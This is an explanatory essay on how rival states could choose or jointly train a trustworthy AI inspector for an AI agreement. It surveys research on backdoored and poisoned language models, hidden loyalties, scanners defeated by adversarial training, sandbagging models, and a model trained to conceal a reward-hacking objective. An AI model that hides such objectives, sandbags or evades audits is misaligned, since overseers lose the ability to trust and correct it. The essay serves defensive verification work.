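In October an OpenAI system disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain problems. According to CIRG, this has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. But the disproof does not establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. If P equaled NP, one-way functions could not exist, and neither could the signature backdoor, which depends on them.

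On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. A could build the signature backdoor from almost any secure signature scheme, so it would choose one that remains secure.

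The 2022 backdoor for the other type of neural network depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem. The task is to distinguish a random graph, which is a set of points with lines between random pairs, from one in which someone has secretly joined every pair within a small group of points. As of September 2026, no efficient method was known for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. In November 2026, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* still based encryption on the assumption that no such method exists.

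The theorems hold, but a state with a secret mathematical advance might detect a backdoor that its rival believes to be hidden, and the rival would have no way of knowing. The two companies, for example, knew about their findings for some time before they published anything.

### What searches of real models have found

The largest organised search for backdoors was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its teams had to decide whether a finished model contained a planted trigger, usually without seeing how it was trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set of similar models, but it does much worse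 on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to an input that causes it. It was arguably more successful, but it needs far more computation, and the number of possible texts makes it infeasible for large language models. It also could not recover a signature trigger, because that would amount to forging a signature.

TrojAI also found what it calls natural trojans, shortcuts that a model picks up by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An opponent can exploit these just like planted triggers. This makes it hard to assign blame, because if B finds a phrase that makes the inspector approve anything, A can say that the flaw arose by accident, and may be right. The two states also could not reliably repair the model and keep using it, since Reese and colleagues regard the complete removal of trojans as an unsolved problem.

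A newer scanner does better on small language models. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) by how likely it is to belong to a trigger, using a statistic computed from the weights without running the model. In two small language models, one with 360 million weights, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The top ranking was still correct in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers untouched, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those layers on clean data to hide the backdoor.

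But in eight models trained with a penalty meant to defeat the ranking, the scanner's overall result no longer pointed to the trigger. The trigger token still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, so a better scanner might recover it. A could then train against that scanner too. B must choose its scanner before it certifies the model, whereas A can withhold a model until it passes every scanner A knows of.

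Auditing games test human investigators instead. One group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model, and others try to find it without being told what it is. In a game that Marks and colleagues held in 2025, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its trainers scored it, and extra training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This is the most encouraging result for B, but B might not get A's training data, and A would have more time and more reason to hide an objective than a research team playing a game.

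Another game dealt with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. An inspector that sandbagged could answer "cannot tell" whenever A's records were damning. According to *AuditBench*, query access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions against drawing any detection rate from its game, because it had only ten models and one team of auditors. Several methods that look inside the model seemed promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. *AuditBench* partly provides a common yardstick by comparing auditing tools on models with a range of hidden behaviours and varying how strongly each model resists admitting to its behaviour. Even if a tool scored well on such a benchmark, B would not know how A's methods compared with those of the benchmark's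 builders.

### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty may be harder to detect than a backdoor, because there may be no trigger phrase for a scanner to find. Lamerton and Roger built what they believe are the first test models with a hidden loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held suitable views. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted another politician.

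The auditors could query the models but not examine the weights. They tried five techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of a reply for the model to continue, and collected 30 responses with each. When they did not know whom the model favoured, they detected nothing, even if they knew what triggered the favouritism. An automated auditing program did no better.

B would start with an advantage because it already suspects that the model favours A. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of responses from the three main models. Untampered models never produced such a response in these tests, so an auditor who kept asking would have caught all three. But Lamerton and Roger also trained further models with the loyalty examples mixed into much larger amounts of ordinary text. When those examples made up 12.5% or 6.25%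 of the data, direct questions exposed the loyalty in only one response out of 30. At about 3%, they never exposed it, although the loyalty was still active in more than half of the relevant conversations.

Giving the automated program more information also produced false alarms. When it was told both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest untampered model behaved as if it were loyal in 70% of the audits, compared with 40% for its tampered counterpart. A state that used leading questions to look for bias could therefore appear to find it in an honest inspector.

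Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate samples of the training conversations for anything worrying. It picked out planted examples even in the diluted sets, though it gave more false alarms as their proportion fell.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B might not need to find a backdoor if it could make one harmless. One approach is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the answers, which cancels any trigger smaller than the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a larger trigger. For text, the nearest equivalent would be to paraphrase A's records before the inspector reads them. That would destroy a signature disguised as a checksum, but it might also destroy evidence, and A could instead hide a signature in the meaning, for instance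 by choosing which of two harmless facts each message mentions.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. They illustrate the idea with a program *P* that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at a fixed limit, and gets a random 15% of its inputs wrong. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y* directly, a user picks a random number *u* and computes

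(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*),

with *P* doing each of the three steps. Every step is right about 85% of the time, so the whole answer is right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with fresh values of *u* and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls rapidly towards zero. The user never learns which inputs *P* gets wrong.

The method for AI models works similarly. It queries the model only on inputs that look like random ordinary ones, where a backdoor almost never fires, and works out the answer to the real question from the replies. It needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the model beyond what the user can check. But it does assume that the true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to one that a few simple patterns largely determine, such as a short decision tree. The paper also shows that no such method can work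 without some assumption of this kind.

The number of chip-hours in a log is a linear function of its entries, so the method could protect that calculation, but A and B would use ordinary code for it. Nobody knows how to split the question "was the purpose of this run forbidden?" into random, harmless questions whose answers combine to give the right answer.

### Why the making of the weights matters more

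If A trained the inspector alone, examining the finished weights can give B reason to reject the inspector but little reason to trust it. The examination is still worth doing because it would catch a careless attacker and make tampering harder for A. But B would learn more from evidence of the program, data and random numbers A used to produce the weights. Checking the data is the most promising defence against a hidden loyalty, and checking the source of the random numbers rules out the backdoors that even a full inspection of the weights provably cannot find.

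Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers to the trainer. This suits a bank that buys a model from a supplier, but not A and B, because B could tamper with the numbers itself. The two states would have to generate the numbers together and then check that the training run used them.

The training data would still be hard to check. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which about 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights, so B would have to find a few hundred documents among many millions. Goldwasser and colleagues add that proof of honest training helps mainly when both parties have already agreed on the training method. If A is well ahead in AI and also designs the method, B will have to judge whether each unfamiliar choice reflects expertise or sabotage.

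## Which models could the two sides choose from, and how could they pick one?

A and B could use a model trained by A, B or a third country, one that somebody has already published, or one built for the job. In every case someone had the opportunity to tamper with the model, but who that was depends on the choice.

| Candidate | Who could have tampered | Capability in late 2026 | Evidence of origin |
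|---|---|---|---|
| A's own model | A | The strongest, if A leads in AI | Whatever A discloses |
| B's own model | B | Some months behind A's | Whatever B discloses |
| A third country's model | Its developer, its government, or a rival that infiltrated either | Probably behind the leaders | The developer's records, if both states can see them |
| An existing open-weight model | Its developer, up to the day of publication | The best are some months behind the best closed models | Dated public copies of the weights, but seldom the data |
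| A fully open model | Its developer, though in public view | Well behind the best open-weight models | Weights, data and code |
| A purpose-built model | Whoever builds it | Depends on the budget and the starting point | As much as A and B agree to record |

Outsiders can get text into the training data of any of these models. According to Fortune (2026), a study in *Nature* found that five American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. One rival's text is therefore already in the training data of the other's models, whether or not anyone intended it.

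The capability gap is easier to measure, though the measurements come from interested parties. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance, which makes its result more credible, but some of the tests are secret, so China cannot repeat them. A and B might not even agree on which candidate is the most capable.

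A third country's model may not be neutral, because its developer may have started from weights that A or B published. Researchers disagree about how much of the original model's behavior survives when another developer modifies it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model, derived from one of DeepSeek's, that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the original had denied. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Backdoors can also survive further training.

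Fully open models come with the best evidence of their origin. The best known are the OLMo series, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025. If the rivals were the United States and China, only Apertus would come from outside both countries. B could search Apertus's training data for planted documents and rerun parts of its training, which it couldn't do with DeepSeek's weights alone. But the largest Apertus model of 2025 has 70 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of the leading models, and would probably miss more in a muddled archive.

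A purpose-built model could have both good records and a capable starting point, but building it would give each state a new chance to tamper. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure among the risks of cooperation between rivals.

### A model older than the agreement

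A and B could choose a model whose developer published it before anyone foresaw an inspection agreement. The developer would have had no reason to plant a backdoor for use in the inspections. If both states, or independent archives, saved copies when the model was published, matching hashes would show that nobody has changed the file since.

Shumailov and colleagues proposed their trusted model in 2025, so a model older than the idea would have to date from 2024 or before. Choosing one that old would mean giving up a lot of capability. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, solved 25% of a set of real software problems, while V4 Pro, which came fifteen months later, solved 74%.

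States also had some motive to tamper with older models, though a weaker one. A state that wanted hidden access to widely used software had reason to plant a general-purpose backdoor long before anyone discussed inspectors. Both states have also had years to look for accidental flaws in an old model, and old models may be unusually easy to exploit. In CAISI's tests, agents built on a DeepSeek model from May 2025 followed malicious instructions planted in what they read 12 times as often as agents built on the leading American models. This weakness matters more than most because an inspector reads files that the host supplies. A and B could train the old model further to correct the weakness, but whoever ran that training could tamper with the model.

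### Do models take their own country's side?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has strayed into its airspace. The researchers swapped the countries' names, and also asked which side had acted less justifiably, so that a model that preferred the first answer would not appear biased. They kept the 31 of the 79 scenarios on which the models answered the two questions consistently.

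Researchers tested seven open-weight models from American, French and Chinese developers. They compared the base version of each model, trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which the developer had trained further to behave as an assistant. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the further training moved the model towards its developer's side, and all three Western models moved against China.

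Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight, although a test that also used the sizes of the shifts gave a probability of about 3%. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. The result is suggestive enough for A and B to prefer starting from a base model, but Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have biases that their questions did not reveal.

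Larger models differ in which political figures they favour, too. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model how favourable its description was. Compared with Chinese models working in Chinese, American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

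The language of the question can matter as much as the developer. CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and with 7% in English. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on an earlier list, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading party claims in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. A single inspector could therefore hold English and Chinese records to different standards. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that switching language was the most effective way to change a model's stance. It attributes some of the bias to the original training text. If so, starting from a base model would not remove that part of the bias.

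A model can also decline to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often, and the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. In an inspection, a refusal would presumably count as "cannot tell", which would help a host with something to hide. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. They found censorship in every group, including the Western models, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

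A model's country of origin does not always predict how it will answer. On one moral questionnaire, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found no sign that Chinese models answered more like Chinese people than American models did. A model may even judge its own country's citizens more harshly. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings from four models on 4,800 statements, varying the supposed author. All four models agreed less with a statement when told its author came from China, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 24% compared with unattributed statements.

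None of these experiments asked a model to read a developer's records and judge compliance. National sympathy could have little effect on a model's answer about chip-hours, but more on its answer about the purpose of a run. A and B could first remove names and nationalities from the records, though the language they are written in would still reveal the host.

### Do models favour their relatives?

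A's engineers probably use A's models to write code and summarise meetings. If the inspector comes from the same model family, it will be reading code and summaries written by related models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered the questions, then ranked all eight answers to each one without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and all eight favoured their own answers. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, a model does not appear biased merely because it writes good answers.

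Models also favor answers from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four older open-weight families gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Familiarity may explain much of this. Each word of their own family's text was roughly twice as predictable to the judges, and adjusting for predictability shrank the effect by 61%. If familiarity is the cause, removing names from A's files would not help.

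Asking yes-or-no questions with objective answers does not eliminate the problem either. For *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict that failing code would pass when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The effect is smaller than that ratio suggests, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all cases correctly and the ratio compares small numbers of errors. Most other models had much smaller ratios, and a few showed no such bias. Still, in an inspection those rare errors would be missed violations, and they would mostly favor one side.

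This is a reason to choose an inspector unrelated to either state's models. But Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data and on other models' outputs. There is also no settled way to measure how closely two models are related.

### Telling bias from sabotage

Simple tests can reveal ordinary bias. Germani and Spitale gave DeepSeek's model a statement supporting Taiwan's independence. Its agreement was 85% when they described the author as "a person" and 0% when they described the author as "a person from China". Its written explanation openly cited the One-China principle. Either rival could run the same kind of test by changing a few words. Once A and B know the size and direction of such a bias, they can reject the model, adjust the question or accept the disadvantage.

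A saboteur would choose behaviour that tests for slant miss, so a model's measured slant doesn't indicate whether it contains a backdoor. DeepSeek's weakness against planted instructions could come from hurried safety training, but CAISI's figures don't rule out sabotage.

### Choosing from a list of five

Employers and unions face a similar choice when they need an arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling binds both. An agency usually sends them a list of candidates. Suppose A and B have a list of five models: Alpha, which A made; Beta, which B made; New, a recent model from a third country; Open, a fully open model; and Old, which dates from 2024. A cares more about capability, and B cares more about being able to check the data, so they rank the models as follows.

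| Rank | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha | Beta |
| 2 | New | Open |
| 3 | Open | New |
| 4 | Old | Old |
| 5 | Beta | Alpha |

In alternate striking, the parties take turns removing a name until one is left. If A starts and each state honestly strikes the remaining model it likes least, A removes Beta, B removes Alpha, A removes Old, and B removes New, which leaves Open as the inspector.

A can do better by thinking ahead. It strikes Open first, although it has no objection to Open, because it can still strike Beta on its next turn. The best result B can then get is New, which A prefers. If B starts instead, the same reasoning leads to Open. When both states play strategically, whoever strikes first has the advantage, so they should toss a coin to decide who starts. Whoever starts, each state can always use its two strikes to avoid the two models it ranks lowest.

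Arbitration agencies often use a simultaneous procedure called veto-rank. With five names, each party secretly vetoes two and ranks the other three, and the surviving name with the best combined rank wins. With three models, each state has one veto. If both states choose honestly, they both veto Old, and a lottery decides between New and Open, which are tied. But A may expect B to veto Old and use its own veto on Open instead. If B reasons the same way and vetoes New, only Old survives, the model both states like least.

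*On the Selection of Arbitrators* (De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) proposes a sequential alternative called shortlisting, in which one party picks three of the five names and the other chooses from those three. Ideally, no other name would suit both parties better than the chosen one, and neither party would rank it below the middle of its list. The paper proves that no simultaneous procedure can guarantee both conditions for every set of preferences when the parties act strategically. Shortlisting can, if the parties reason correctly. A would offer New, Old and Alpha, and B would choose New.

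They also tried both procedures on 158 students, who chose among five options worth between nothing and a dollar. Under veto-rank, only 26% to 50% of choices were truthful, depending on how far the two players' preferences conflicted. With the set of preferences for which veto-rank worked worst, another option would have been better for both players in 19% of its outcomes, compared with 7% under shortlisting. With another set, the two procedures did about equally well. States would have more time to think than students, but practice did not remove veto-rank's bad outcomes in the experiment, and in some cases they became more common.

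### When one side knows about a flaw

De Clippel and colleagues assume that each party knows the other's ranking. This is reasonable for a union and an employer who have dealt with each other for years and receive the same résumés, but much less so for A and B.

Suppose A has secretly found a way to make Open approve anything. Open is now A's real first choice, while B still believes A ranks it third. A strikes Beta and then Old, as an honest A would, and B strikes Alpha and New. B gets the model it wanted and may think A chose its strikes badly. Shortlisting fails in the same way, because A can offer Open, Old and Alpha and let B choose Open. B's strikes protect it only from models it already distrusts. If the flaw were in Old, B could keep Old out, so A gains most by searching for flaws in the models B likes.

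Governments do keep such knowledge to themselves. A former US official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months. A and B could promise to exchange all their test results before choosing, but neither could check that the other had shared everything.

A random draw makes a secret flaw less valuable, as long as neither state can reject too many models. If each could reject any number, A would reject everything except Alpha and Open, and B would reject Alpha, leaving only Open in the draw. If each can reject only one, three models remain, and A's chance of getting Open is one in three. The drawback is that the draw may produce Old. To make the draw fair, each state can commit to a secret whole number. They then reveal their numbers, add them, and use the remainder after dividing by three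 to select the model. A state that refuses to reveal its number would have to forfeit the choice.

A single draw at the start still leaves B exposed, because A can wait for the result and cheat only if Open is drawn. A new draw for every inspection, held after the host has frozen its records, would be better. If Open never catches A and the other two models each catch 80% of violations, A has a 53% chance of being caught each time it cheats. That is well above the 20% needed to deter A in the earlier example of a forbidden run. Even if A could fool two of the three models, the chance would be about 27%. But A and B would have to vet all three, and related models may share a blind spot.

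## Can rivals build the inspector together?

If A and B distrust every existing model, they can build one together. They would agree in turn on the specification, the architecture, the code, the data, the random numbers, the training site and the final file. Since the late 1980s, arms-control engineers have worked on equipment that two rivals can both trust, but their machines were far simpler than a neural network.

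### What arms-control engineers built

A nuclear warhead gives off gamma rays whose energies reveal details of its design. An information barrier measures this radiation but shows the inspecting party only "pass" or "fail". Brookhaven, an American national laboratory, developed one of the earliest, CIVET. Engineers at Sandia later adapted it into TRIS, which compares a warhead's radiation with a stored template from a warhead both parties accept as genuine. Yan and Glaser report that in tests at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components.

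Rivals also worked on such devices together. In 2000, American experts showed Russian officials a system that checked six properties of plutonium. In 2009, Russian scientists, with support from two American weapons laboratories, demonstrated their own device to a joint audience at Sarov. The device reported whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms, and whether its isotope mix was typical of weapons.

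Britain and Norway, two allies with good reason to help each other, went furthest in sharing the design work. From 2007 they developed one barrier jointly and built a prototype in each country. They wrote its software in both a high-level language and low-level assembly code to see which was easier to authenticate. In 2012 they tried the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. It worked in the laboratory, but their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls it a research tool and says that using it in real inspections would be challenging.

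*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concluded that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable, widely accepted system. Lack of demand was part of the reason. American researchers had hoped to check plutonium from warheads at a Russian store, but Russia decided to keep only plutonium in unclassified forms there. The treaties that did take effect required less, and Baker describes inspectors who mostly looked, counted and used tape measures.

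The technical reason was that nobody could show a complex chip contained nothing extra. A modern chip's components are too small for X-rays to resolve. Cankaya cites researchers who made a malicious circuit by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The inspecting party might also want to examine the device after an inspection, when it could still contain the host's secrets.

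### Simpler machines and random selection

Kütt and Glaser based their barrier on an old processor, the 6502 in the Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit. It dates from the 1970s, so it is implausible that anyone planted a flaw in it to defeat warhead inspections that nobody had yet designed. The computer sorted gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compared the counts with a template. It clearly distinguished a valid test object from an invalid one in 150 measurements of each.

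*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with no digital electronics. It has about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The paper leaves open how the parties would check where the parts came from and authenticate the detector and its power supply.

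This approach won't work for an AI inspector. A 6502 manages perhaps 10,000 multiplications a second, so a model with 70 billion weights would need nearly three months to produce one word, even if the computer had enough memory. An old model has the same advantage of age as the old chip, but it isn't as simple.

For equipment that is too complex to check completely, MacArthur and colleagues propose random selection. The host approves several identical copies of a device. The inspecting party then picks one at random for the inspection and takes others home to pull apart. Suppose A supplies ten devices, and B uses one and dismantles three. If A has tampered with *k* of them, and dismantling always exposes tampering, A's chance of getting a rigged device into the inspection undetected is

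*P*(*k*) = (*k*/10) × C(10 − *k*, 3) / C(9, 3),

where C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from *n*. A does best by rigging two devices. Even then it succeeds only 13% of the time, and B catches it 53% of the time. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities are not well understood.

Random selection works when A has to decide which copies to rig. Ten copies of a weights file with matching hashes are identical, so either all of them contain a backdoor or none does. B already has one copy to take apart and would learn nothing new about hidden behaviour from nine more. Training ten different inspectors wouldn't help either if the same poisoned data went into all ten. Random selection is still useful for the computers that run the inspector.

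### Specification, architecture and code

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz suggests building trust in stages. Engineers compare the output of each stage with the last output they trusted. An exact comparison checks that two files are identical, usually by their hashes. A functional comparison checks that the new output does everything the previous stage required and nothing else. Brotz expects functional comparisons to leave some doubt, and notes that many of the tools for them do not exist yet.

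A and B can make functional comparisons as far as the code. No tool can compare the finished weights with the code and data to confirm that the weights do nothing extra. But if both states have agreed on the code, the data and the random numbers, and repeating the training gives the same file, they can compare the weights exactly, so it is worth examining each of those ingredients closely.

In the specification, A could propose a definition of "training run" that leaves out a technique only A uses. B can look for gaps by testing the wording on invented cases. Brotz's method also requires the specification to list every permitted function, so that anything unlisted is forbidden. That is feasible for a radiation detector, but no one could list everything a language model can do.

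The architecture consists of the network's layers and the connections between them. A could add a connection that detects a trigger and carries a signal straight to the output. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) showed that such a backdoor in an image classifier survives even complete retraining, because training changes the weights but not the architecture. B's best protection is to insist on a standard published architecture and make A justify every departure from it, including a frozen random first layer. B should also check how the model divides text into tokens. If B's language needs twice as many tokens as A's, the inspector can read only half as much of B's records at a time.

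Code is short enough to read, but reading it does not always reveal tampering. In 2015 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, sponsored a contest to write a warhead-checking program that looked legitimate but secretly approved fakes. In the winning entry, two files used different sizes, in bytes, for the same number. A and B could each write the training program separately from the same specification, give both versions the same random inputs and investigate any difference in the results. They would also have to agree on the order of the arithmetic, or harmless rounding differences could hide deliberate ones. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies a related method to arms-control equipment. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to outsiders who find flaws.

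### Poisoned documents

The data is much harder to check because there is so much of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes what were then the largest experiments on poisoned training data, run by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed, and the 250 or so that Lamerton and Roger mention were enough at every size. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, the largest dataset would have required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

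The main backdoor in these experiments simply made the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. Teaching an inspector to approve A's forbidden runs but judge everything else correctly might take more poisoned documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and a useful inspector would probably be larger. Still, B can't assume that a bigger dataset will dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

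Suppose A hides 250 documents among 100 million. To have a 95% chance of coming across at least one, B would have to read

*m* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 250/100,000,000) ≈ 1.2 million

documents chosen at random. At a minute each, that is about a year's work for ten people. A state can afford this, or have its own AI model read all 100 million. The real difficulty is recognising the poison, since a planted training log could look like any other log with an odd identifier in it.

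A and B could give each other a veto over the data. This would stop either from adding documents that the other distrusts, but A could also reject every example of the kind of violation it plans to commit, so that the inspector never learns to recognise it. To prevent this, the states would need to require a minimum number of examples of each kind of violation and allow each state to supply some of them.

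A and B could take most of the text from public archives that predate any plan for an inspector, applying the same idea as with the old processor. Old text may still contain propaganda or poison meant for language models in general, but probably nothing aimed at these inspections. It also contains few examples of how to judge a training log, so A and B would have to write new ones, though far fewer of them. If A hid 250 poisoned examples among 50,000, B would need to read only about 600, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of coming across one.

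### Traits that pass through harmless data

Real examples of violations are scarce and often secret, so the two states would be tempted to have an AI model write artificial ones. This is risky because a model can pass on its traits through data that seems unrelated to them, as *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a second copy of the same original model on what remained. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

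In a more worrying case, the teacher model had learned to write insecure computer code and had become hostile in other ways. Its student models, trained only on filtered numbers, gave harmful answers about 10% of the time when asked ordinary questions. Another AI model, asked to look for hidden traits in the data, did not reliably find them.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models, and some simple mathematics shows why the shared start matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. Let *J* be the table of how the original model's outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step to imitate the teacher moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the overlap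 between that move and the teacher's own change is proportional to

Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The step can therefore never move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the examples are about. The proof covers one small step, but the experiments suggest the effect persists throughout training. If the student starts from different weights, Δ has no particular meaning for it and the argument fails.

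Nobody has shown that a preference for one state in judging compliance can spread this way, though a preference for A doesn't seem very different from a preference for owls. If A and B start from an open-weight model, neither should generate training examples with that model or anything derived from it. A promise from A isn't enough, because B can't reliably tell which model wrote a text. The two states could generate the examples together, using a teacher model from a different family whose weights both have hashed, or they could pay people to write them. A teacher from a different family could still produce ordinary poisoned examples.

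### A random seed that neither state controls

Training also needs random numbers, mainly for the starting weights and the order of the examples. A program can generate all of them from one short number, the seed. To choose a seed that neither controls, A and B can each commit to a secret number and then reveal it, much as they could to draw a model at random, although the order of the steps matters more here.

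1. They fix the architecture, code and data, and record the hashes.
2. Each secretly picks a random 256-bit number, *r*_A or *r*_B.
3. Each publishes a commitment to its number, *c*_A = H("A" ‖ *r*_A) or *c*_B = H("B" ‖ *r*_B).
4. Once both commitments are public, each reveals its number, and the other checks it against the commitment.
5. They combine the numbers into the seed *s* = *r*_A ⊕ *r*_B.

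The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. One honest state is enough to make the seed random. Whatever number A has committed to, each possible seed corresponds to exactly one value of *r*_B, so if B picks *r*_B at random and A does not know it before committing, every seed is equally likely.

The commitments include names so that A cannot copy B's commitment, wait for B to reveal its number and then reveal the same one. The two numbers would cancel, making the seed all zeros. A could still wait for B to reveal its number, work out the seed and refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. The states can agree that if A refuses, B's number alone becomes the seed. A then has a choice of two seeds, which at most doubles its chance of getting one it wants. If the states instead started again after each refusal, A could keep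 trying until it got a seed it wanted.

A joint seed blocks backdoors that depend on doctored random numbers. It also stops A from training a thousand inspectors in secret and proposing the seed that gives the most useful flaw. The seed sets the order of the training examples as well, which matters because researchers including Shumailov showed in 2021 that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by choosing the order of ordinary training data. But a joint seed does nothing against poisoned documents, hidden connections or malicious code that work with any seed. The parties also have to fix the data before drawing the seed, because if A knew the seed first, it could choose documents to suit it.

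### Lessons from cryptographic ceremonies

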